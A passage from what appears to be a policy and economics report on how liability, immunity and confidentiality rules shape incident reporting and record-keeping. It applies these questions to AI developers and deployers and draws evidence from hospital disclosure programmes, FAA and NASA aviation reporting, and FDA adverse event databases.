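Their model has one authority and one penalty, but an AI developer may also have to pay damages to the injured person, who can use the report as evidence. Suppose the developer above has caused one injury worth $1 million in damages, and that its report would raise the plaintiff's chance of winning from 20% to 50%. If it stays silent, it expects to pay $100,000 in fines and $200,000 in damages. If it reports, it expects to pay the same fines but $500,000 in damages. Even if the regulator waived the fine for reporting, the developer would still expect to pay $200,000 less by staying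 silent. A safe harbour that covers only the fine would therefore not make reporting worthwhile here, but one that also barred the plaintiff from using the report could.

For near misses there is often no fine to reduce, so a developer gains nothing under this scheme by reporting one.

### Confidential settlements

A firm can also keep a damaging record private after a plaintiff has found it, by paying the plaintiff not to disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2005 article by the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum on firms' incentive to settle lawsuits to hide how harmful their products are.

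In the log example, such secrecy might make the firm more willing to keep records. Suppose the firm keeps its log under the original negligence rule, and the first plaintiff to obtain it accepts the full $1 million and agrees to say nothing. The other six sue without knowing that the log exists and win 20% of the time. The firm's total cost is $2.3 million, which is less than the $3.6 million it would pay if all seven had the log but more than the $2 million it would pay without one. If the log had cut injuries to five, the total would be $1.9 million and the firm would keep the log.

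Secrecy can make a firm more willing to keep records, but it prevents anyone else from seeing them. It also gives the firm less reason to make its product safer, because customers who don't hear about the injuries it causes keep buying it.

### Liability on the deployer or the user

In the example so far, the firm that could keep the log also paid any damages. With AI, these may be different parties. Suppose only the developer can build the log but only the hospital is liable. The log would cost the developer $0.1 million and save it nothing, so the developer doesn't build it.

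A contract can change that. Under the strict liability figures, the hospital would pay $8 million in damages without a log and $5.6 million with one, so it would pay up to $2.4 million for a log. A recourse claim, which lets the hospital recover part of its damages from the developer, would also give the developer a reason to provide one. If the hospital could recover even 5%, the log would save the developer $0.12 million, slightly more than it costs.

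But contracts can also pass on an incentive to avoid records. Under the original negligence figures, the log would raise the hospital's damages from $2 million to $3.5 million. The hospital would then prefer a tool without a log, and a developer that wanted its business would have a reason to leave the log out.

If the nurse is liable instead, the developer again saves nothing by logging, and she has much less bargaining power as a customer than the hospital. She also probably can't pay $1 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which *liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) covers. If each user could pay at most $40,000, a log would save all the users together $96,000 even under the strict liability figures, which is less than the log costs. Making the developer pay whatever users cannot would restore its reason to log. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara,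 Manna and Singh, 2025) attributes a similar proposal to a 2005 model by Hay and Spier.

In a University of Barcelona working paper, De Chiara and colleagues ask whether the developer or the operator of a generative AI system should be liable. The operator is whoever decides whether to act on the output, such as a doctor who asks the AI whether a risky treatment is suitable. The AI's answer is correct when it is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates, so an AI that is reliable 60% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. The doctor can pay to check the output, which exposes some hallucinations but not all. The developer can pay to make the AI more reliable, but nobody else can see whether it has.

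If the doctor alone is liable, she checks the AI's advice whenever doing so benefits society on balance. But the developer invests nothing in improving the AI, because it has no damages to avoid and can't charge more for improvements that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the doctor may follow bad advice because the developer will pay for the harm. Concern for her reputation may still make her careful, and sometimes too careful.

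Whether operator or developer liability is better depends on how good the AI already is. Operator liability can be better only when the AI is good enough to use but still needs checking. Once the AI is accurate enough, developer liability is always better in the model. Human checking and AI accuracy can also undermine each other. If a doctor catches 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer gains 80% less from extra accuracy, so better human checking can result in a less accurate AI.

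Most of this conflict arises because only the developer knows how accurate the AI is. If everyone could see its accuracy, operators would pay more for a better AI, and operator liability alone would give both parties the right incentives. Reliable public data on failures could therefore partly substitute for developer liability. An indemnity may also partly substitute for it. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output could commit the company to preventing infringement.

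Another rule in the economic model makes the doctor liable unless she checked the AI's output. This leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability to the developer. If a court can verify that she checked but not what she found, a doctor who cares little about her reputation could discover a hallucination, go ahead anyway and still escape liability. Hospitals under such a rule would have much more reason to add a "reviewed" box to their records than a field for what the reviewer found.

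The model covers checking but not logging or reporting. The doctor may notice a failure before she acts on it. If she doesn't and someone is hurt, the model assumes that the court always learns of the harm and awards full compensation. It therefore leaves out patients who never find out that an AI contributed to their injuries.

### Evidence that the developer controls

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, allow for failures that nobody can prove. In their model, the developer first decides how easy its system will be to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can impose its ordinary penalties only if evidence emerges, which happens with probability

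*p* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*)

where *t* is auditability, *m* is monitoring, and *α* and *β* measure how much evidence each produces.

The developer makes its system only as auditable as buyers require, because anything more would cost money and expose it to more penalties. The firm in the log example made the same choice, but here the threat comes from a regulator. The deployer monitors less if switching to another supplier would be expensive, since proof of a failure is of little use to a customer that can neither credibly threaten to leave nor obtain compensation. Less monitoring produces less evidence, so the developer spends less on prevention.

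In the paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing. It is 37% with high switching costs and 27% with low switching costs. Adding strong independent audits, which neither company controls, reduces the chance to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

They then add mandatory incident reporting. Until prevention is complete, the developer's effort is

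*e* = (*λF* × [*H* + *Δ*] + *μρ*) / *k*

Here *λF* is the size of the evidence-based penalty, *H* is the developer's exposure through auditability and monitoring, *Δ* is the exposure from independent audits, and *k* reflects the cost of prevention. The new term is *μρ*, where *ρ* is the share of reportable incidents that reach the regulator in usable form and *μ* is the scale of the resulting penalties. A law that covers few incidents has a low *ρ*, so it adds little. Liability for the harm itself, whether or not the developer's records reveal it, enters the formula in the same place as *μρ* and also increases prevention.

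The auditability of the developer's system stays at the minimum under both policies, so liability in this model makes AI safer without producing better records. Deployers also monitor safer systems less, because there is less to look for. A drop in monitoring data after a change in the law could therefore be a sign that systems have become safer.

The model treats *ρ* as a fixed number and leaves out the decision whether to report, which is a serious gap. If a report could help plaintiffs, a developer facing more liability might report less. *ρ* would then fall as liability rose, and the two policies would partly offset each other.

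### Predictions to test

The models and the log example give the following predictions, which data could contradict:

- Developers that face negligence claims write fewer or vaguer failure analyses when plaintiffs can obtain them, and more candid ones when a statute shields them.
- Developers that face an adverse inference keep more logs, but many of these contain little beyond what the rule demands.
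- Developers under strict liability investigate more failures and give users more warnings than developers under negligence, provided that claimants can win without the developer's records. If claimants need those records, the difference shrinks or disappears.
- When only deployers or users are liable, developers log less, except where indemnities, recourse claims or customers' demands give them a reason to log.
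- Liable deployers check AI outputs more than deployers that can pass the cost to a developer, and deployers that can easily switch suppliers monitor more than those that can't.
- Users who escape liability by checking the output leave more records of having checked than of errors they found. Liability has little effect on logging when the users who bear it cannot pay.
- For all three parties, lower fines for prompt reporting bring in few extra reports if plaintiffs can use them. Barring that use brings in more, and near misses respond only to the bar.

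## Changes in liability and immunity rules in hospitals and aviation

Hospitals and aviation regulators have repeatedly changed what happens to people who report a failure. Comparing reports before and after each change is the most direct way to test the predictions above, although other things usually changed at the same time. The table lists four changes with usable figures. The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator.

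| Change | Protection for people who report | Effect on the count | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois hospital discloses errors and offers payment early, from 2004–2006 | None in law | Nearly doubled | Departments paid more if they failed to report harm |
| NASA takes over the FAA's reporting programme, 1976 | Waiver of FAA penalties, already in place in 1975 | Rose about tenfold | Confidentiality, and support from pilots' and controllers' groups |
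| FAA logs near-collision reports on arrival, 1985 | No change | Count for 1984 rose from 299 to 589 | Nothing, since this was a recount |
| FAA counts aircraft flying too close under a non-punitive system, 2012 | No punishment for reporting | Rose from 1,895 to 4,394 | Some facilities began detecting incidents automatically |

None of these changes protected anyone from a lawsuit. Patients in Illinois could still sue, and the FAA can waive only its own penalties.

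### Early disclosure in Illinois and Michigan

The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago introduced a new process for responding to patient harm in 2004 and added full disclosure in April 2006. The process, called Seven Pillars, works roughly like this:

1. Staff or patients report an incident, anonymously if they wish. A risk manager is on call at all hours.
2. If the incident harmed a patient, a team has 72 hours to investigate and look for the root cause. If it didn't, the report goes into a database, and staff decide later whether it was a near miss worth studying.
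3. The hospital tells the patient or family what it found, including whether the care was reasonable.
4. If the care was unreasonable, the hospital apologises, waives its bills and, where warranted, makes an early offer of compensation.
5. Staff use the findings to change how the hospital works.

*The "Seven Pillars" response to patient safety incidents* (Lambert, Centomani and Smith, 2016) analysed the hospital's records from 2002 to 2014 as an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and checks whether its level or slope shifts afterwards. Incident reports nearly doubled and malpractice claims halved. Legal fees, settlements and the total cost per claim also fell, and the effects lasted more than seven years.

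The Illinois hospital volunteered its findings to patients and still paid less, whereas the firm in the log example paid more once plaintiffs could see its log. One likely reason for the difference is that the example left out settlements and legal fees, and a hospital that makes an early offer can avoid years of those fees. Some families may also sue mainly to find out what happened.

It is less clear why staff reported more. The hospital praised prompt reporters in its safety newsletter and charged departments more for malpractice insurance if they failed to report harm. Its own staff linked the doubling of reports to these efforts. If the surcharge caused most of the increase, then liability led to more records, because the hospital used malpractice costs to penalize departments that didn't report.

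The study had no comparison hospital, and its two starting dates make it unclear where the "before" period ends and the "after" period begins. American hospitals were also paying more attention to patient safety at the time, so reports might have risen anyway. *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* describes similar trends elsewhere, with reports rising and claims falling, and suggests the COVID-19 pandemic as a partial explanation. The reported incidents and the events that led to claims overlapped very little, so a hospital can collect many more incident reports without capturing the failures that patients sue over.

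A trial in ten other Chicago-area hospitals had a better design: five adopted the process and five served as controls. Carolyn Clancy, who headed the federal agency that funded the trial, described its early results in a 2012 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine. Incident reports and disclosures had increased at the five hospitals that adopted the process, but the controls had not yet begun to send data. Clancy noted that settlement offers might take longer in the trial hospitals than at the University of Illinois, where the hospital's liability cover included its doctors. A case that also involved an outside software developer would probably take even longer.

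The University of Michigan's health system adopted a policy of fully disclosing mistakes in 2001. Clancy wrote that the policy had a reputation for halving the cost per claim, and that 98% of the faculty physicians approved of it. The cost figure suggests that admitting mistakes costs a hospital less than its lawyers might fear, but neither figure shows whether staff reported more mistakes.

Few hospitals have started similar programmes. MedStar Health introduced one at ten hospitals in 2014, but Mayer's *A systems approach to communication and resolution program implementation* still described such programmes as the exception. Most of the research on them, like the Illinois study, compares outcomes before and after without a control group. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a literature review, found 18 studies of ways to reduce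 claims and complaints, and 14 of them used this design.

### Compensation and confidentiality laws

New Zealand is the closest example of what happens when patients cannot sue. Since 1974 it has compensated accident victims regardless of fault and, in return, barred most lawsuits for damages over the injuries it covers. Until 2005, however, patients hurt by medical treatment had to show either that someone had made an error or that they had suffered a rare and severe complication. The country then replaced this test with a broader category called "treatment injury", which allowed doctors to help patients claim without helping to prove a colleague's mistake.

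A rise in claims after the reform would not by itself show that blame had been keeping injuries out of the records, because claims should have risen anyway once more injuries qualified. The reform also kept the existing bar on lawsuits, so it tests only whether findings of fault suppress claims, and it does so imperfectly.

Denmark's Patient Safety Act, which took effect in January 2004, requires health professionals to report adverse events and forbids employers and health authorities from punishing anyone for reporting. The act introduced the duty, the protection and the national reporting system together, so there is no earlier national count for comparison, and even a large number of reports could be due to the duty alone. Danish patients already claimed compensation mainly through an insurance scheme and rarely went to court, so fear of lawsuits was probably a smaller obstacle to reporting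 there than in the United States.

American lawmakers have instead changed the confidentiality of reports, with some laws increasing it and others reducing it. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a privilege for reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and studies them. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record. It is similar to the shield in the log example.

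In November 2004, Florida voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which gives patients access to a hospital's records of adverse medical incidents, including internal reviews that state law had previously protected. Hospitals argued that the federal privilege should prevail where the two conflicted. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court rejected that argument for incident records that state law required hospitals to keep.

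Florida hospitals therefore lost protection at about the time that hospitals in other states gained it. If fear of discovery suppresses records, Florida's staff should have written fewer or vaguer reports than staff in neighbouring states. Testing this would require counting and reading internal reports in both places, which is difficult because the federal privilege restricts who may see them. Hospitals also choose whether to join a patient safety organisation, and those that join may already have been more willing to report.

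### Caps on damages

Some American states cap what malpractice plaintiffs can win for pain, suffering and other non-economic losses. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) followed hospitals over time and found that these caps were associated with higher rates of preventable adverse events. The natural explanation is that hospitals take less care when injuries cost them less.

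This finding is about safety because it concerns how many patients hospitals injured, not how many injuries staff reported. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harm events a year and staff report 14% of them, the share in the older HHS OIG review. If a cap causes 10% more harm, reports will rise from 140 to 154 even if staff are no more willing to report. An analyst who had only the reports might conclude that limiting liability had encouraged staff to speak up.

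There is also little theoretical reason to expect caps to change record-keeping, because a cap reduces what a firm pays whether or not it kept a log.

### Hyman and Silver's objection

In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine wrote that the threat of malpractice suits discourages the disclosure of errors. Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, call this the conventional wisdom and conclude that it is wrong. They found no rigorous evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages error reporting. How often doctors and nurses reported errors, or discussed them with patients, correlated poorly with their risk of being sued.

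Hyman and Silver attribute the silence to other causes: the medical profession shames people who make mistakes, staff are overworked, care involves many separate providers, and hospitals often lose money when they improve quality. If these are the main causes, abolishing liability would produce few extra reports and lose any safety benefit that liability provides. Hyman and Silver think this benefit is substantial, citing anaesthesia, which became safer as the risk of lawsuits grew. In their view, the main weakness of malpractice law is that so few injured patients make a claim.

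They also point out that drug companies, manufacturers and drivers can hide their mistakes too. The argument that liability does more harm than good because it leads people to hide errors would apply to most of tort law, and doctors would need to explain why only they should benefit from it.

The Illinois results fit this view fairly well. Reports nearly doubled while patients kept every right to sue, so liability cannot have been an insurmountable obstacle to reporting. The reasons hospitals gave HHS OIG for missing harm events also fit, since hardly any concerned lawsuits. The caps study supports the claim that weaker liability makes care less safe.

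But the Illinois hospital did change the threat that lawsuits posed to its staff. A nurse who expects the hospital to investigate, apologise and settle has less to fear from filing a report than one who expects to defend that report in court years later. Liability may have been suppressing reports, and the programme may have removed much of the threat without changing the law.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that the studies above count reports, while liability may matter more for what people write in them. Staff could file twice as many reports but leave out whose decision caused the harm, and a count would not detect the omission. Hyman and Silver show that the conventional wisdom lacked proof, but they do not show that liability has no effect on candour.

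They would also reform malpractice law, in part by capping damages as a reward for hospitals that report and reduce errors. Unlike an unconditional cap, this would give hospitals a reason to report.

### Immunity for near collisions, 1968–1971

Reporting a near miss usually carries little risk for the person who reports it, because nobody has been hurt. Pilots are an exception. The FAA can fine a pilot or suspend a licence for breaking its rules even if the flight lands safely, so a pilot who reports a near collision may be confessing to an offence.

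By the late 1960s the FAA had concluded that many near collisions went unreported for this reason. Under its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report revealed a violation. On written request, it would also withhold the report and the names from the public. The promise did not cover lawsuits.

The FAA planned to run the study for one year. That December it extended the policy and wrote in the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) that reporting had been successful, but it gave no figures. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity again so that officials could measure the effect of other safety changes. The immunity ended on 31 December 1971, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972). The agency still asked pilots to report and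 said it would respond with corrections rather than discipline.

Accounts of what happened after the immunity ended come mainly from people with a stake in the matter. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts testimony from a 1979 congressional hearing that reports then fell so dramatically that the FAA abandoned the programme. The aviation groups that testified were trying to save a later immunity. According to the same testimony, the earlier immunity lasted only about a year, but the FAA's own circulars show that it lasted four. Without yearly counts of reports, the testimony is weak evidence for a large effect.

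Reporting schemes also close for other reasons. According to the FAA, the Civil Aeronautics Board dropped an earlier voluntary scheme because the reports had become repetitive after three years.

The British government considered the same problem in 1971 and disagreed with the FAA. According to Hansard (1971), the MP Norman Tebbit asked for a trial period without discipline for people who reported near collisions. The minister refused, saying there was no evidence that discipline deterred pilots from reporting, though a trial would have provided some evidence either way. Tebbit replied that air traffic controllers had told him it deterred them.

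### From the FAA to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction and barely missed the mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* notes that this airline quickly warned its own crews, but that other airlines never heard about the near miss.

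In spring 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect safety reports and waived penalties for people who sent them, but it received few. Eisenbraun attributes this partly to pilots' and controllers' belief that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over as an intermediary. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* states that the new Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in its first quarter. Eisenbraun puts the increase in reports at about tenfold.

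The FAA had offered a waiver both before and after the handover, so immunity may have been necessary for the jump but was clearly not enough to cause it. The main change was who read the reports. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also began urging their members to take part, and the FAA's *NASA Reporting* credits much of the system's success to its industry advisory committee.

NASA's procedure protects reporters in a way that a waiver cannot, because it leaves NASA with very little to give a plaintiff's lawyer who asks for the report. An analyst reads the report, calls the pilot if anything is unclear, and then removes every identifying detail, with a target of 72 hours. NASA mails the strip with the pilot's name back to the pilot as proof of having reported, and destroys the original report within weeks.

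To win the industry's support, the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. As a result, a researcher could learn that crews were misreading an instrument but not which aircraft had it. An AI incident database with the same rule would not identify the product or version involved.

The system also leaves out the cases where liability matters most. If a report describes an accident, NASA forwards it to the accident investigators with the reporter's name attached. Reynard, then the system's director, argued in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that fear of liability distorts accident investigations but is usually absent from incident reports, because most incidents create no liability. The success of NASA's system therefore shows that people will describe their own mistakes when nobody is hurt and the regulator cannot identify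 them, but not that they would do so after an injury.

### The 1979 fight over immunity

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end the waiver. NASA would still keep reporters' names secret, but the FAA could punish a violation it learned about from another source. Bond said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

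John Burton, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, disputed the figures. He found that about 28% of the halted cases failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA in time whether a report existed, and another 40% because of shortcomings in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA's staff checked about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. Supporters of the waiver pointed out that the system was receiving over 5,000 reports a year, when its designers had expected 2,000, and that about 70% concerned human error.

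Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. "Use immunity" means that the FAA cannot use the report itself against anyone. "Transactional immunity" means that it cannot punish the violation at all, however it learns of it. Bond wanted to abolish the second and keep the first. The compromise, which took effect in July 1979, wrote use immunity into the regulations and narrowed transactional immunity:

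- Before the change, one report protected everyone involved. Afterwards, it protected only the person who filed it and could prove having done so within ten days.
- The FAA could now finish its investigation and record a violation, although it would not fine the reporter or suspend the licence.
- The waiver no longer covered people with an earlier violation on record. A later version limited this to violations in the previous five years.

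The system continued to receive many reports after the waiver was narrowed. It had received 16,000 in its first three years. Reynard counted more than 297,000 after 19 years, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives an annual total of 32,000.

Some of that growth may be an effect of the new rule. One report had previously protected the whole crew, but now it protected only its author, so each crew member had a reason to file. Eisenbraun predicted that this could keep the number of reports up while changing what they contained, and that people who had already lost their immunity might stop reporting. Air traffic and awareness of the system also grew, so the totals cannot show the effect of narrowing the waiver alone.

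Reynard, an experienced manager, thought that a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but that use immunity was essential. No one tested this judgement by removing use immunity, but it agrees with the prediction that barring the use of reports matters more than reducing the penalty.

### Changes in how the FAA counted

AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* reports that the incidents recorded in the FAA's figures for 2012 rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in a year. Non-punitive reporting may explain only part of the increase. A new system let people report without fear of punishment, but some facilities had also started to detect incidents automatically, and automatic reports do not depend on immunity. Aviation Today (2013) quotes an FAA official as saying that the agency was now identifying potential problems that might otherwise have gone undetected.

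The FAA also noted that high-risk incidents had fallen as a share of the total. New reports mostly about minor events would lower that share even if the number of high-risk incidents stayed the same or rose. Federal auditors were not convinced that better reporting explained the whole increase.

Large errors can occur even when neither liability nor penalties are involved, as an earlier correction shows. In 1981 the government fired about three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike. The FAA then often cited a fall in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. The Aviation Consumer Action Project, a consumer group, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database.

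Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, explains how the FAA undercounted near collisions. Staff entered a report only after an inspector had investigated it, but inspectors never investigated some reports, and regional offices never sent others to headquarters. When the FAA recounted, its total for 1983 rose from 286 to 475 and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589. Near collisions had been increasing since the strike.

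The pilots had already reported these missing cases, so broader immunity would not have recovered any of them. The FAA may have had less reason to look for missing reports while it benefited from the low numbers, but Moore attributes the gap to procedure. From January 1985 the agency required offices to forward every report as soon as possible, logged each one on arrival and allowed 90 days to investigate.

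The correction also affects comparisons between years. Pilots and crews reported 758 near collisions in 1985, which is about 150% more than the original count for 1984 but 29% more than the corrected count. If the FAA had introduced a new immunity in January 1985, its supporters could have credited it with more than doubling the number of reports, when most of the increase came from entering reports that pilots had already filed.

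## Adverse event reports for drugs, vaccines and medical devices

Pilots who write to NASA mostly describe flights that ended without injury, whereas makers of drugs and medical devices must report injuries that their own products may have caused. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes most of these reports, so plaintiffs' lawyers can read them. Fear of lawsuits has not been enough to stop companies from reporting. The FDA's databases hold tens of millions of reports, partly because the law requires them and partly because lawsuits generate them.

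### Who files reports, and what they contain

The FDA has kept separate databases for drugs (FAERS), vaccines (VAERS, which it runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) and medical devices (MAUDE). In March 2026 it launched a single platform, AEMS, to replace FAERS and display VAERS reports, and it planned to add MAUDE in May. Researchers still use the old names.

| | FAERS | VAERS | MAUDE |
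|---|---|---|---|
| Must report | Manufacturers | Manufacturers; clinicians, for certain listed events | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities |
| May report | Anyone else, including patients, clinicians and lawyers | Anyone else | Anyone else |
| Manufacturer's deadline | 15 days if serious and unexpected; otherwise quarterly or yearly | 15 days if serious and unexpected | 30 days; five working days if urgent action is needed |
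| Main contents | Patient, drug, reaction, outcome, treatment dates, reason for treatment | Patient, vaccine, symptoms, dates | Device, maker, type of event, dates, description, maker's comments |

The device rules go further than the AI laws described earlier because they cover many near misses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer must report even a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. About 65% of the reports that manufacturers filed between late 2019 and the end of 2022 concerned malfunctions.

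It is harder to establish who files drug reports. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million reports on the FDA's new platform, 48.8% from health professionals and 48% from consumers. But the platform includes manufacturers' reports under "health professionals", so the figures do not show how many came from companies. Lawyers filed 3.6% of drug reports between 2003 and 2011.

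Manufacturers file the vast majority of device reports, according to MedTech Dive, and *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use* puts the share from hospitals and other facilities at about 5%. Manufacturers often only pass on what a surgeon or patient told them, so these shares are weak evidence of who noticed the failure.

### Reports that lawsuits generate

A company that learns of an injury from a legal complaint usually has to report it as an adverse event. Lawyers can also report injuries directly. A surge in lawsuits can therefore increase the number of reports even if the product has become no more dangerous, an effect known as stimulated reporting.

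Many patients sued the maker of the acne drug isotretinoin, alleging that the drug had given them inflammatory bowel disease. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) found 2,214 reports of the disease from 2003 to 2011 in FAERS, the FDA's adverse event database. Attorneys had filed 1,944 of them (87.8%), physicians 132 and consumers 112. The study estimated that the attorneys' reports had inflated the statistical warning signal almost sixfold.

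Analysts often measure such a signal with the reporting odds ratio:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*)

Here *a* is the number of reports linking the drug to the reaction and *b* the number linking it to any other reaction, while *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other drugs. A ratio of 1 means the reaction makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for others. The method doesn't require knowing how many people take the drug, because a popular drug attracts more reports of every kind. But it assumes that people are about equally likely to report each reaction, and lawsuits over a single reaction violate that assumption.

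Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, calculated a ratio of 579 for bowel disease from 5,278 reports, about 85% of them filed by legal professionals. Removing those filings and leaving the other counts unchanged would cut the ratio to roughly 87, which would still look alarming. Some of the remaining reports may have come from patients and doctors who had heard about the lawsuits, so excluding lawyers' reports may not remove all of their influence.

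Reports linking isotretinoin to bowel disease cluster between 2009 and 2014, and since 2018 there have been fewer than ten a year. Over the same period, total reports about isotretinoin stayed above 2,000 a year. If the drug had been causing bowel disease as often as the earlier reports implied, doctors and patients should have kept reporting it. Chen and colleagues still describe the link as controversial.

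Stimulated reporting also occurs with vaccines, although American vaccine makers have unusually strong protection from lawsuits. Most people who claim a vaccine injury must first apply to a federal no-fault compensation programme. *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (2006) used a word search to find VAERS reports related to litigation. In the years before 2004, these reports made up most of those about neuropathy, overdose and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and many of those about autism. Protecting manufacturers from lawsuits may therefore do little to prevent stimulated reporting if claimants can still seek money elsewhere.

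Reports on Essure, a contraceptive implant made by Bayer, may be the largest distortion in the device database. The FDA received about 6,000 of them in 2018, roughly half as many as in 2017. RAPS's *FDA updates on Essure postmarketing study* says that Bayer submitted most of the 2018 reports and that they related to litigation. Bayer stopped selling Essure at the end of 2018, but the FDA received more than 30,000 further reports over the next two years, over 90% of which cited litigation, according to MedTech Dive. In 2021 the total fell to 3,701, and 63% of those reports cited litigation.

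Those totals leave out an even larger set of events, taken from social media posts in which women described problems with the implant. Bayer obtained the posts during the lawsuits. According to Citeline's *Essure*, the FDA allowed the company to file one form a month for potentially thousands of these events. FDA's *Problems Reported with Essure* lists ten spreadsheets containing 57,802 events, including 57,099 serious injuries and 115 deaths, and warns that the events are not necessarily separate cases. Neither the count of ten forms nor the count of 57,802 events is therefore the number of women injured.

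The reports may still be true. About 91% of the social media events concerned possible removal of the implant, which is a serious outcome if it happened. Without the lawsuits, Bayer would probably not have searched those comment threads, and the FDA might never have heard from many of the women. Liability produced these records, but they came years late and are almost useless for estimating risk.

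### Late and hidden reports

Plaintiffs have also accused manufacturers of withholding reports. ICIJ's *Essure injury complaints buried by Bayer lawsuit claims* (2020) covers one such allegation. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor, told ICIJ that underreporting makes it harder for the FDA to identify a safety problem.

Ross also worked on the best study of late reports, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025). For 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, it compared the date on which the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. About 600,000 reports, or 14%, were demonstrably late, and two-thirds of those arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of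 patient safety concerns* says that over 1.2 million missed the deadline, but this includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates.

Companies were demonstrably late with 7% of death reports, 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. If they delayed mainly out of fear of lawsuits, they should have been slowest to report deaths. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how a few companies handle complaints. However, the data cannot show why companies were late, and a company that wanted to hide a delay could misstate when it learned of the event or play down the event itself. MedTech Dive notes that deaths are often reported as injuries or malfunctions.

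The FDA itself kept many other reports out of public view. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, which began in the late 1990s, some manufacturers could send the agency periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and these summaries did not appear in MAUDE. After Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of the programme in 2019, the FDA closed it and released records of more than five million events. The programme was meant to save the agency and manufacturers work, so those records would probably have been missing from MAUDE even if nobody could sue.

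Manufacturers can still group certain malfunctions into one report, so a single entry may represent many failures, but these summaries are now public. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 552 of 903 AI-enabled devices were eligible for this kind of reporting.

### Why hospitals file so few device reports

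Hospitals submit a low share of the reports partly because of the reporting rules. A hospital must report a death that a device may have caused to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but it normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then reports to the FDA, and the event enters the database under the manufacturer's name. Hospitals have no federal duty to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so a manufacturer may never learn of a near miss that it would have had to report.

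Liability is a weaker explanation than it first appears for why hospitals file so few device reports. Federal law bars plaintiffs in private lawsuits from using a hospital's device report, unless whoever made the report knew it was false. This protection is close to the "use immunity" that Reynard considered essential in aviation. Manufacturers' reports have no equivalent protection, yet manufacturers file nearly all device reports.

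The bar may not fully reassure hospitals, because it covers the report to the FDA but not necessarily the e-mails and notes behind it. The hospital also has to notify a company it may later face in court, as under the EU's AI Act. Still, if hospitals held back mainly for fear that plaintiffs would use their reports, this protection should have led them to report more.

Workload and weak enforcement probably matter more. Doctors who implant devices have described reporting as cumbersome and futile, since they rarely hear what happened to their reports. Starting in December 2015, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals and found that some had not sent in required reports of deaths or serious injuries. Staff often did not know the rules. Manufacturers employ people to handle complaints and depend on the FDA for permission to sell their products. They also receive complaints from every hospital that uses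 a device, so they would file more reports than any one hospital even if the FDA enforced the rules equally.

### Two rulings that shielded manufacturers

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law damages claims over devices that have gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), it blocked claims that generic drug makers had given inadequate warnings, because federal law requires them to use the same label as the brand-name drug. Both rulings reduced companies' liability but left their duty to report adverse events in place, so researchers could use them to test whether liability affects reporting.

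There seems to be no study that isolates the effect of either ruling on reporting. Counting reports before and after would not be enough, because a shield could change the count in several ways:

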